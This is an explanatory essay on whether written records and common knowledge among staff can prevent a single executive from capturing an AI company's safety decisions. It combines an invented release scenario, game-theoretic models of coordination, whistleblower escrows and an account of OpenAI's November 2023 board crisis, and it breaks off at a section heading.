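# Can records and common knowledge stop one executive from taking control of an AI company's safety decisions?

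## What capture by one person means and what a record can do about it

Companies that build advanced AI systems have rules about who may decide whether a system is safe enough to train, use or release. These rules, together with the bodies and reviews that settle such questions, make up a company's safety governance. It usually includes a board of directors, a safety committee, and internal teams that test each system before release. Part of its purpose is to keep any one leader from making these decisions alone.

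Capture by an individual happens when one person gains effective control of decisions that the rules assign to others, whether or not the rules change. If an executive persuades the board to abolish its safety committee, there will be votes and amended documents on record. An executive who keeps the committee but stops awkward cases from reaching it leaves much less evidence. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how this less visible kind of capture could have happened at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, under its arrangements at the time. The chief executive, after consulting the board, appointed the group that weighed the dangers testers found in new models, and that group decided which cases to send to the board. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it depended on the chief executive's appointees for information,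 so its veto could lose most of its force without anyone breaking or amending a rule.

In a small, invented example of this pattern, an AI company requires its safety committee to review every new model before release. The chief executive wants to release a model on Friday. On Monday the chief executive tells Ruth, who leads the team that trained it, that the committee has waived its review. On Tuesday the chief executive tells Daniel, who runs the servers that customers will use, that the company's lawyers think the rule does not cover this model. In fact, the committee has never heard of the release and the lawyers have never looked at the question. If Ruth and Daniel go ahead with the release, the chief executive will have made a decision that belonged to the committee.

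The everyday form of capture is a release that the wrong person approved. There are also much larger fears, such as a chief executive using AI to become a dictator, which the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* treats as all too plausible.

### Authority, investors and honest disagreement

Capture means taking control of a decision that belongs to someone else, so most of what a powerful chief executive does is not capture. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which applies to OpenAI and many other American companies, the board manages the business or directs those who do, and officers have whatever duties the bylaws or the board give them. A board may therefore give its chief executive control of the budget, hiring and quite possibly the final word on releases. If the directors do so knowingly, they may be unwise, but those decisions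 then belong to the chief executive. Capture is harder to identify when directors agree because of false information, or when a series of lawful acts, such as transfers and dismissals, removes everyone who would have brought bad news to the committee. Each act may be within the executive's authority, but together they can still give the executive control over a decision that belongs to someone else.

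Outside pressure can also push a company away from its safety rules, and some legal scholars consider it the greater danger. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that the constituencies around private AI companies in the American tech world may threaten their missions more than traditional shareholders do. It predicts that the usual governance tools will keep failing to prevent "amoral drift" at OpenAI and at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

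Records can do less against capture by investors than against capture by one person. Investors' demands remain when the chief executive is replaced, and they don't need to be hidden. Everyone at the company may already know that the backers want the model released by spring, so writing it down changes little. Capture by an individual more often depends on different people knowing different things, and a shared record can remove those differences. The two kinds of capture can also occur together, since an executive whom investors favour is harder to dismiss.

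An honest dispute over safety is different from capture. Suppose two engineers read the same test results and disagree about whether the model is ready, and the committee hears both and approves the release. The engineer who lost the argument has no complaint of capture, because the people entitled to decide had the facts and made the decision. The committee may still be wrong, but a Delaware court would be reluctant to ask whether it was. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully, in good faith and mostly free of conflicting interests, even if it turns out badly. Outsiders can find it hard to tell an honest dispute from capture. "We have tested it enough" may be an opinion or a lie, and they need some account of what the speaker knew at the time to tell which.

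### Who can stop a chief executive

The board is the first check on the chief executive because it can dismiss them, but directors see the company largely through management's reports. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on what its officers tell them. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted that a board may assume the company's employees are honest unless it has grounds to suspect deception. A written warning can supply those grounds, and a director who reads one and keeps trusting the executive without asking questions may later have to defend that choice.

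The same opinion held that corporate officers, as well as directors, have a duty to report red flags upward, and that they are liable only if they act in bad faith. In the episode, Ruth and Daniel would have that duty if they are officers. It is uncertain how much the duty matters in practice, because the court dismissed the McDonald's suit about five weeks later, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023).

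A safety committee has a narrower power that can take effect sooner. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021.

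The foundation's board can also remove the company's directors, but when this structure began in October 2025, the two boards had the same members apart from Kolter. Page Hedley, a former employee cited in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, thought this seriously undermined the power because the directors would have been removing themselves.

Staff have no formal vote in most of these decisions, but they see what happens first-hand and can leave. According to a Brookings essay, AI researchers have unusual influence because few people can do the work and demand for them is enormous. Investors can withhold money and, if they hold enough votes, replace directors, but they can also use that power to protect an executive they like. Courts get involved late, after somebody sues, and they need evidence.

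Regulators can step in earlier, but the events that alert them tend to be formal. OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires 21 days' written notice before the foundation consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, and advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority. A chief executive who bypasses the committee without changing its authority triggers neither requirement. The agreement also provides for quarterly meetings between senior company figures and the attorney general's office, where the bypass might come to light if the people attending know about it and choose to raise it.

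### Four uses of a record

A record is a lasting account of what people said, knew or decided, such as minutes, memos, messages or system logs. Delaware's statute on officers requires little record-keeping. One officer must record the proceedings of stockholders' and directors' meetings, and that officer can also be the chief executive unless the company's own documents forbid it. The duty does not cover a conversation in someone's office.

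Suppose, though, that Daniel is uneasy and enters what he heard in the release file. On Wednesday the safety committee's secretary reads the entry and learns for the first time that the company is planning a release. An entry can be useful in this way even if it isn't strong evidence, as long as the right person reads it before Friday.

A record used as proof may not be needed until later, but it has to meet a higher standard. Say the release goes ahead and a director asks about it six months later. The chief executive recalls telling both colleagues that the review was still to come. Ruth has a note, dated that Monday evening, of the chief executive telling her that the committee had waived it. Her note is better evidence than her memory, but worse than a message from the chief executive would have been, since she could have misheard. Its value as proof depends on who made it, when, and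 whether anyone could have altered it since; how many people have read it matters little.

A record can also deter misconduct, even if it never exposes any. If every waiver had to appear in a log that the committee's chair read each morning, the chief executive would have known on Monday that a false claim of a waiver was likely to come out by Tuesday, and might not have made it. But an executive who expects emails to surface can use the telephone instead, so a sparse record may mean either that the executive acted honestly or that they avoided putting things in writing.

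The remaining use of a record is to help people act together. Ruth could refuse to hand over the model, and Daniel could refuse to put it on the servers. Each expects that refusing alone would only get them replaced and damage their career, but each would refuse if sure the other would too. A message might be enough to move them if each can see that the other has received it.

### Two private conversations and one email

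After Tuesday, Ruth and Daniel both know that the model is going out without a review. This is mutual knowledge, meaning that everyone in the group knows the fact but may not know that the others know it. Ruth doesn't know what the chief executive told Daniel, and she thinks he may believe the review took place. If she objects, she expects to be alone. Daniel is in the same position.

On Wednesday the committee's secretary sends one email with both their names in the address line. She writes that the committee has neither reviewed the model nor waived its review, that it knows of no legal advice on the matter, and that the release is due on Friday. The model's unreviewed status is now common knowledge: Ruth knows that Daniel knows it, Daniel knows that Ruth knows it, Ruth knows that Daniel knows that she knows, and so on without end. Ruth and Daniel also each learn something new, because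 the email exposes two false excuses. But if the secretary had written only that the model was going out unreviewed, which both already knew, the email would still have changed what each could assume about the other.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001). The entry also includes a puzzle showing that announcing a fact can change what people do even when they all already know it. Two people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, which both already knew, and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped her face. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then infers that her own face is messy, because the other would have wiped hers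 at the first ring if she had seen a clean face. Both reach for a napkin at the second ring. With ten messy diners, it takes ten rings. The diners could not begin this reasoning without the announcement.

A real email does not quite create strict common knowledge, because Ruth cannot be certain that Daniel opened it. Blind copies are a bigger problem. Van Eijck and Sietsma point out that a person on blind copy knows that the open recipient knows, but the open recipient does not know that the hidden one does. If the secretary had written to Ruth and blind-copied Daniel, Ruth would have felt as alone as before. *Common Knowledge in Email Exchanges* (2011) gives formal conditions under which a group can gain common knowledge that someone sent an email, and proves that, within its model, open messages alone cannot reproduce the effect of a blind copy.

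In practice, people seem to rely on a looser form of common knowledge. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) gave participants stories in which two characters knew of an event, such as a car crash, and varied what each knew about the other. When the characters had watched the event together, participants' average confidence was 87.7% that both knew of it, and still 72.5% for a belief with six layers of "she knows that he knows". Confidence in the layered beliefs was far lower when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge.

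The researchers also asked whether beliefs nested to any depth would be justified. Participants said yes 63.3% of the time for the public event and 23.3% for the one-sided case, where the correct answer was no. An employee who wrongly assumes such shared beliefs among colleagues may act and find that nobody joins. The participants were judging fictional characters and had no job at stake, so the figures are much better evidence of how people interpret a public event than of how many would act on one. Acting is a coordination game, in which each person's best action depends on what the others do.

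### The chain from a fact to an action

For a record to stop an executive who is already getting round the rules, five things have to go right.

1. **Someone records the fact.** Daniel writes down what he heard instead of shrugging it off.
2. **The record survives.** Nobody deletes the entry, and the file does not expire before anyone needs it.
3. **It reaches someone with power to act.** The secretary can pass it to a committee that can halt the release. A note in Ruth's desk drawer gets no further than the second link.
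4. **That person believes it.** The committee's chair may have known the chief executive for ten years and Daniel for ten minutes.
5. **Enough others back the action.** The committee can order a halt, but people like Ruth and Daniel have to carry it out, and the board has to stand by it when the chief executive objects.

The link that failed varies a good deal between real cases. If each of the five links held 80% of the time, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold about a third of the time. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic when an executive is working against the record, because someone who can have messages deleted can often also choose who briefs the board, and can describe the person complaining as disgruntled before the complaint arrives. Common knowledge, by contrast, helps the fifth link most but can also help the second and fourth, because a message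 that thirty people have openly received is hard to erase and awkward for a director to dismiss.

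## When people who know about misconduct act together: the game theory

Ruth and Daniel each had to guess what one other person would do. In a larger group, each person has to guess what many colleagues will do, and a wrong guess can have serious consequences. Game theorists have worked out how confident a person needs to be that others will act before joining in, and why some ways of spreading news create that confidence while others don't. Their results depend on an exact definition of common knowledge.

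Let K(E) stand for "everyone in the group knows E". The group has common knowledge of E if K(E), K(K(E)), and so on without end are all true. In 1969, David Lewis looked for something finite that could produce this endless list. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe 2001) illustrates the approach with eye contact. When two people make eye contact, both know that they are making it, and every further layer follows from that.

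Robert Aumann's 1976 definition gives a test for common knowledge. The test starts with the actual situation and every situation that someone in the group thinks possible. It then adds every situation that someone would think possible if one of those were the actual one, and so on. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in all of these situations. Before the secretary's email, Ruth and Daniel both knew that the model was going out unreviewed, but for all Ruth knew, Daniel had heard nothing. If he had heard nothing, he might have thought that the committee had reviewed the model as usual. The fact was therefore not common knowledge, because it is false in a situation two steps from the actual one.

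### Ten people and a threshold

Suppose ten senior staff at an AI company find out that the chief executive is bypassing the safety committee. Each has to object or stay silent without seeing what the others do. If at least six object, the board has to listen, and each objector gains 3. If fewer do, the chief executive can deal with them one at a time, and each objector loses 9. Those who stay silent get 0 either way. The units are arbitrary, but an objector loses three times as much in failure as they gain in success.

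Anyone who objects needs at least five of the other nine to do the same. Call the chance of that P. Objecting pays 3 with probability P and costs 9 with probability 1 − P, so it is at least as good as silence when

3P − 9(1 − P) ≥ 0, which means P ≥ 9/(3 + 9) = 0.75.

If each colleague objects independently with the same probability, P follows from the binomial distribution:

| Chance that each colleague objects | Chance that at least five of nine object | Average payoff from objecting | Better choice |
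|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −3.0 | Stay silent |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | −0.2 | Stay silent |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | +1.8 | Object |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | +2.8 | Object |

Even when each person puts the probability that any given colleague will object at 0.6, all ten stay silent. Above about 0.61, all ten object, so a small change in what people expect of each other can decide whether anyone objects. Both outcomes are stable because nobody gains by being the only one to change course.

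The ten therefore need more than common knowledge of the misconduct, because all of them may have read the same email about the bypassed committee and still expect one another to stay silent. They also need a shared reason to expect action, such as a named colleague announcing in front of everyone that the objection will be made at Thursday's meeting and asking who will join.

If protection against retaliation cut the loss from 9 to 3, the confidence each person needed would fall from 75% to 50%, which is part of the case for legal reporting channels. Speaking up becomes less attractive if everyone benefits from a safer release, so that silent colleagues also gain 3 when the objection succeeds. A person then gains by speaking up only if exactly five others do, because otherwise their objection doesn't change the outcome. When each colleague objects with probability 0.7, the chance of exactly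 five is about 17%, and the chance of fewer than five is about 10%. The expected gain from speaking up is 3 × 0.17, or about 0.5, and the expected loss is 9 × 0.10, or about 0.9, so silence is now better at 0.7 as well.

Chwe distinguishes this kind of free riding, which requires a change in people's incentives, from coordination problems, which require only a change in their expectations. Real disputes over a release probably involve both. Better communication will do less to get staff to object if they privately hope that somebody else will.

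### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that sending a message and asking for a reply can completely fail to build confidence, however many replies arrive.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel play this game, with invented numbers. This time only Ruth can see whether the committee has reviewed a model, and in one release out of five it has not. If both refuse to release an unreviewed model, each gains 3. Anyone who refuses alone, or refuses when the review took place, loses 9. Anyone who goes along gets 0. When there has been no review, Ruth's computer automatically messages Daniel's, his confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-in-ten chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one is. Ruth and Daniel each see only how many messages their own computer has sent.

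1. **Daniel receives nothing.** There was probably nothing to report (a chance of 80%), though Ruth's message may have vanished (2%). He goes along with the release.
2. **Ruth's computer sends the first message and hears nothing back.** Either her message vanished, with probability 0.10, or it arrived and Daniel's confirmation vanished, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The first explanation has a 53% chance of being right, and if it is, Daniel is going along. Ruth therefore has at most a 47% chance of company. She needs 75%, so she goes along too.
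3. **Daniel's computer confirms the first message and hears nothing more.** By the same sum, there is a 53% chance that his confirmation vanished. Ruth would then be in the position just described, and she would go along. So he does as well.
4. **The argument repeats.** After fifty messages, whoever is waiting for the fifty-first still thinks it slightly more likely that their own last message vanished than that the reply did.

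Ruth and Daniel never refuse together, even when both know there was no review and each knows that the other knows. If this had been common knowledge, both could have refused safely.

The confirmations stop Ruth and Daniel from refusing together. Suppose instead that Ruth's computer sends one message and the system allows no reply. Ruth is 90% sure that Daniel has it, which is more than the 75% she needs. If he does have it, he knows that she is refusing, so both can refuse with less communication than before. It also helps if one of them would refuse regardless, since the other then needs to know only that. Chwe makes the same point about two friends on a crowded bus who are deciding separately whether to get off. If one of them will get off anyway, the other doesn't need to wonder what that friend knows.

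*Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, shows that the result also holds for more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. Employees may therefore have less basis for acting together if their company discusses a problem in a dozen separate team meetings than if it discusses the problem once in front of everybody.

### When being fairly sure is enough

The electronic mail game suggests that common knowledge is unattainable, because no real message is certain to arrive. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker standard called common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes it to that degree, and so on. When p is close to 1, people can coordinate roughly as they could with common knowledge. *Beyond unison* uses this result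 to explain why musicians standing in a circle can coordinate without strict common knowledge.

With a single message and no replies, Ruth and Daniel reach common p-belief at 90%, enough for a game that requires 75%. With endless confirmations, they can't get above about 47%, even though both may be certain of the fact. This is because the large doubt at the end of the exchange spreads back through all the earlier steps.

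The ten staff also don't need certainty. Suppose one of them sends an open email proposing a joint objection, everyone knows that each recipient has a 70% chance of opening it before the meeting, and all who open it plan to object. Anyone who has read it can estimate about a 90% chance that at least five others have too, and can assume that the other readers have made the same calculation. A 60% chance of each recipient opening the email would not be enough, so it may be worth reading the proposal aloud.

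So far, we have assumed that all ten people agree on how serious the misconduct is. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin did much to develop the theory of global games, which deals with people who each have slightly different private information. In a global game, each of the ten estimates what a successful objection would be worth, with a small private error. We also assume that some possible cases are so grave that anyone would object alone, and others so trivial that nobody would ever object.

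A person whose estimate puts them exactly on the line between objecting and keeping quiet doesn't know whether they are more or less worried than their colleagues. So the number of colleagues who are more worried, and will therefore object, is equally likely to be anything from zero to nine. In five of those ten cases, at least five colleagues object, which gives a 50% chance of success. At those odds, objecting makes sense only if the gain is at least as large as the loss. The staff would need to expect a gain of about 9, and with a gain of 3 they all stay silent.

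This result is more pessimistic than that of the plain threshold game, in which both outcomes were possible. Here even tiny private doubts rule out the joint objection, though it would leave everyone better off. Public information can make it possible again if that information is accurate enough compared with what people know privately, because everyone can use it to predict what their colleagues think. For the same reason, people give a public report more weight than its accuracy alone justifies, and its mistakes affect everyone at once.

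### How people play these games

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) tested whether publicity makes people more willing to take a joint risk. The researchers ran four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one set-up, participants imagined being a baker who could make dinner rolls for a small, safe profit or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns would earn the larger profit only if a butcher made hot dogs, and the butcher would make them only if the price was high enough.

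The participants differed in what they knew about the butcher. The first group learned the price from a messenger who had not told the butcher. The second group knew that the butcher had also heard the price, but the butcher didn't know that the baker had. In the third group, the butcher knew that the baker would hear the price, but didn't know that the baker would learn of the butcher's knowledge. The fourth group heard the price over a public loudspeaker. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, which reports the results that Steven Pinker, one of the researchers, presented in 2016, about 10% of the first group risked making buns, compared with just under half of each of the two middle groups and about 90% of the loudspeaker group.

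Those are large differences, considering that all the participants knew the price themselves. However, the baker had one partner with the same interests, and no boss who might find out. The experiment is good evidence that people notice whether knowledge is public, but it didn't measure how many would join an objection that could end their careers.

People sometimes think there is common knowledge when there isn't, as some participants did when they read De Freitas and colleagues' stories about a car crash. When the researchers instead showed cartoons of two security guards who couldn't see each other, 17.5% of participants still thought the guards were justified in holding beliefs about each other's beliefs, nested to any depth, compared with 89.5% when the guards were in full view of each other.

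This mistake can cost people money. In *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020) ran three experiments with a game called the Canteen Dilemma. The players were 680 people recruited online and two classes of 80 and 42 students. In the game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to have coffee together in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go straight to the office. The online players started with $10 and played up to ten rounds. They lost very little when both made the same permitted choice, and up to $9.21 when they chose differently.

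Going to the canteen at 8:50 is risky, because the colleague may be arriving at 9:00. Going at 8:40 is also risky, because the colleague may be arriving at 8:50 and may go to the office for that reason. The same reasoning applies at 8:30 and at every earlier arrival time. By Aumann's test, it is never common knowledge that there is time for coffee, because a path of ten-minute steps leads from any arrival time to 9:00. The players can avoid every mismatch only by both going to the office every day, which would have earned each of them $9.80.

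Hardly any players found this solution. The online players earned an average of $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with money left. At 8:40, players chose the canteen about 90% of the time. Losing money made the online players slightly more cautious, but they still mismatched later, just at earlier arrival times. After the game, fewer than 4% of participants said that no arrival time would make the canteen safe. Asked about arriving at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both players had arrived before 9:00. Bolander and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have meant "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

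The experiments seem to conflict, because the bakers held back when there was a gap in the butcher's knowledge, while the canteen players went ahead despite a gap. This may be because the bakers' instructions described the gap, whereas the canteen players had to discover it by reasoning several steps ahead. People organising an objection at work are usually in the canteen players' position, because nobody gives them a list of who knows what. Asking for a show of hands would be safer than relying on a feeling that everyone supports the objection.

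### Who knows whom, and who has noticed

Who is friends with whom in a workplace affects how much people know about one another. Chwe gives an example of four people, each willing to act if at least three of them do, counting themselves. Each tells only their friends about this. In the first arrangement, the friendships form a square, so everyone has two friends who don't know each other. Each person then knows that they and their two friends are willing, which makes three. But nobody acts, because each person doesn't know whether the fourth is willing and knows that both of their friends are relying partly on that fourth person.

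If the same number of friendships is rearranged so that three people all know one another and the fourth knows only one of them, the three will act, because each knows that the other two are willing and that they know this about each other. A wide circle of acquaintances is better for spreading news, but for joint action it helps if one's friends know each other. Chwe cites the sociologist Doug McAdam's data on volunteers for the 1964 Freedom Summer civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Potential volunteers who had a close tie to another potential volunteer were more likely to take part, while a weak tie made no difference. The data don't prove that shared knowledge was the reason, since friends may have persuaded each other.

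An executive can exploit this without lying to anyone. If the people who test a model, the people who run the servers and the company's lawyers deal with one another only through the executive's office, each may have doubts but know of only one colleague who shares them. Regular meetings between those teams would make it harder for the executive to take control of safety decisions, even if nobody mentioned misconduct at the meetings.

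Gradual change also keeps people from knowing what others have noticed. Chwe gives the example of Egypt, where the price of a loaf of bread stayed constant for nearly thirty years until Anwar Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, which led to major riots. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. Buyers could tell that their own loaf had changed, but not how many other people had noticed. Cutting safety tests from ten days to nine, then to eight, could work the same way. A company could prevent this by showing all staff the length of every test next to the figure for the previous release.

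### The leader has a microphone too

The same mathematics can help a leader as well as the people who object. Obeying a leader is also a coordination game, since defying one is much safer when others do it too. Chwe quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that a group may obey someone merely because each member expects the rest to. Chwe uses this idea to explain royal processions and other public ceremonies, where everyone in the crowd sees both the ruler and everyone else watching.

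A chief executive can usually email all staff, call a company-wide meeting and decide who speaks at it. The threshold game suggests that such a leader may be able to prevent objections without convincing anyone that the release is safe. In the game, all ten staff object if each thinks that any given colleague has a 70% chance of objecting. Lowering that estimate to 60% is enough to stop them, and a show of unity from the senior team might do that.

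Dismissals can have the same effect. Suppose the chief executive removes two of the ten, and it still takes six to move the board. Each remaining person now needs five of seven colleagues to join instead of five of nine. If each colleague is 70% likely to join, the chance of getting at least five falls from 90% to 65%, and the remaining eight stay silent, although none of them has changed their mind. Removing only one person would have left the chance at 81%, still high enough for the others to go ahead.

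Military coups show what happens when two sides compete to create common knowledge. Singh's *Seizing Power* draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh sees a coup as a coordination game among officers who mostly want to be on the winning side. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the armed forces that nearly everyone already supports them and that any resistance is minor. One way to do this is to seize the main radio station. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that plotters should also shut down the stations they aren't using. Australian Outlook describes his account of how plotters bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already changed sides, which becomes true if enough officers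 believe it.

Singh also found that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often. This may be because senior officers can call meetings and issue orders that others will hear about. But they also command more troops, so the correlation alone doesn't show that broadcasting explains their success.

In the formal model in *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026), plotters move as soon as their chances justify the risk, so the success rate of about half reflects how much risk plotters accept more than the governments they attack. Extra supporters add nothing in the model unless they bring weapons, command or closeness to the ruler. This second result corrects the game with ten equal staff. Daniel, who runs the servers, can stop a release in a way that twenty colleagues in marketing can't, so a leader might need to win over only Daniel.

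Capozza also finds that a reputation for punishing the losing side helps plotters up to a point, because undecided people hurry to join them. If the reputation is too fearsome, potential allies stay away. An executive known to be vindictive may get nervous compliance for a while but have few real allies if the executive's position ever looks weak.

The objection that common knowledge serves whoever creates it is therefore correct, so a company gains little protection from open communication that its leader controls. Chwe's best illustration comes from Richard Wright's autobiographical novel *Black Boy*. A white foreman tells Wright that Harrison, another Black employee, is waiting to attack him with a knife, and tells Harrison the same about Wright. He also urges Wright to let the white staff do the talking. Neither man is angry, but each has reason to arm himself until they meet in the basement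 and compare stories. The foreman's power depends on being the only person who talks to both. The chief executive had the same advantage over Ruth and Daniel until the committee's secretary wrote to them together.

Staff can also use a leader's own event to oppose the leader. Chwe cites the anthropologist Abner Cohen's point that Friday prayers in Islam can display loyalty to a government but also give its opponents an ideal moment to start a rebellion, because the whole community is present. A company-wide meeting gives staff a similar chance if they can ask questions that everyone hears and the leader can't screen. But open action by staff doesn't always weaken a leader. In November 2023, OpenAI staff signed a letter supporting the chief executive against the board that had dismissed him.

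### Sealed complaints and the fear of going first

Somebody still has to speak first, and that person carries all the risk until others follow. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way around this. A person gives a complaint to a trusted holder, who keeps it sealed until a set number of others have complained about the same individual, then passes all the complaints to the authorities. People who file don't know whether their complaint is the first or the one that will trigger the release.

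In the threshold game, an escrow that opens only after six complaints removes the risk of filing. If fewer than six people file, the complaints stay sealed and those who filed lose nothing. If at least six file, each of them gains 3. Staff therefore no longer need 75% confidence, or any confidence, that enough colleagues will join them.

That depends on the complaints staying sealed. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that an unopened complaint leaks and its author loses 9. Filing then makes sense if the chance of enough others joining is at least 0.9/(3 + 0.9), or about 23%. If the chance of a leak is one in two, the threshold rises to 60%, and if a leak is certain, it returns to 75%. An escrow run by the chief executive's own staff might therefore offer little protection. An escrow that opens at two complaints when six are needed to move the board will also expose two people who have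 no chance of winning.

Ayres and Unkovic focused mainly on sexual harassment but also discussed corporate whistleblowing. They expected escrows to also reduce false copycat claims, because people filing later would not know whether there were earlier complaints or what they contained. If two complaints still agreed on the details, each would make the other more credible. But they warned that some complaints would never be matched and could stay sealed for good. An escrow might even reduce the number of complaints that anyone acts on, if people use it instead of reporting directly. They wanted people who had filed to be free to complain openly at any time.

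The best-known working example is Callisto, a nonprofit's service for survivors of sexual assault, which began on American college campuses. In the original design, described in Data & Society's *Callisto using information escrows and game theory to aid sexual assault reporting*, a student could store a time-stamped account and ask the system to notify the authorities if somebody else named the same person. Callisto now notifies matched survivors separately instead, and each can talk to a confidential advocate before deciding what to do. This makes the system less automatic, but it gives people a chance to catch mistakes and change their minds.

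Matches seem to be uncommon. In the 2018–19 academic year, students created 280 records and entered 87 for matching, according to the New York Health Foundation. *Callisto*, an article by the law firm Dordulian Law Group, puts the later match rate at about one in 40 survivors who opted in. A low rate may mean that the service has too few users, or that many offenders harmed only one user. It also means that most people who rely on an escrow can expect to wait for a match and may never get one.

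Matching would be harder still for misconduct by an executive. Lee and Suen (2018), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, model sexual misconduct as a crime whose perpetrators tend to repeat it, which makes the allegations more credible. An executive who bypasses a safety committee may do so only once, in front of several people. Two complaints about it might come from two witnesses, or from two people who heard the same rumour, in which case the second complaint adds almost no evidence.

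The matching rule can also pair unrelated complaints or miss ones that belong together. Callisto's rule checks only that both complaints concern the same person, by comparing a unique identifier that each survivor enters. A rule like that could pair a complaint about safety with a grievance over a bonus. A rule that also required the same accusation would miss Ruth and Daniel, since she would report a false claim about the committee and he would report a false claim about the lawyers, and it is this difference that makes their complaints belong together. A human reader could see that, but would have to read the sealed complaints, so staff would have to trust one more person.

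Small groups make anonymity difficult. If the chief executive told only Ruth that the committee had waived its review, any complaint quoting that remark will identify her once the escrow releases it. And if only two people know about the misconduct, an escrow that requires six complaints will never release any.

An escrow that holds each complaint until a second one arrives could also delay a complaint that would have been enough on its own. The safety committee in Ruth and Daniel's firm could stop the release by itself once it learned of the plan, and Daniel's single entry in the release file was enough to alert it on Wednesday. If Daniel had put the same words into an escrow instead, the model might have been released on Friday while his warning was still sealed.

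## OpenAI in November 2023: a detailed memo and a failed dismissal

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned to the job five days later. One of the directors, co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had earlier sent three of the others a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying. They believed the warning and had the power to act on it, which they did, but almost nobody else at the company backed them in public.

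Much of the public evidence about these events comes from Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and others. Musk helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, so his lawyers had good reason to look for anything that would damage Altman. They questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition on October 1, 2025. OpenAI's lawyers also questioned him and drew out most of the memo's weaknesses. Altman disputes the accusation. At the trial in May 2026, he told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

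### From private talks to reinstatement

Sutskever testified that he had thought about proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but it hadn't seemed feasible to him while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Several directors then left in quick succession. The six who remained were Altman, Sutskever, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the independent directors Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Independent directors are board members who aren't executives of the company and have no material tie to it. Together, Sutskever and the three independent directors could outvote Altman and Brockman four to two.

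It wasn't obvious that they would. Sutskever had little contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023. That October, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director. He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and at one point Sutskever supported her leaving. Anyone who knew only about that conversation would have expected him to side with Altman.

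According to Toner's testimony, reported by Ortutay and O'Brien, the dismissal began when Sutskever got in touch to confide some of his concerns. After several discussions, either D'Angelo or all three independent directors asked whether he had screenshots to support his claims, and he wrote the memo in response. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

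On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director. Its public explanation, which gave no examples, was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

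In a meeting after the dismissal, the company's executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission, a view he disagreed with. He also recalled a proposal that weekend for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed it, and practical obstacles quickly ended it.

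Murati was trying to bring Altman back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. On Monday, November 20, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it too. By Wednesday, Altman was chief executive again under a reorganised board, and Toner and McCauley had lost their seats.

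### What the memo was worth as evidence

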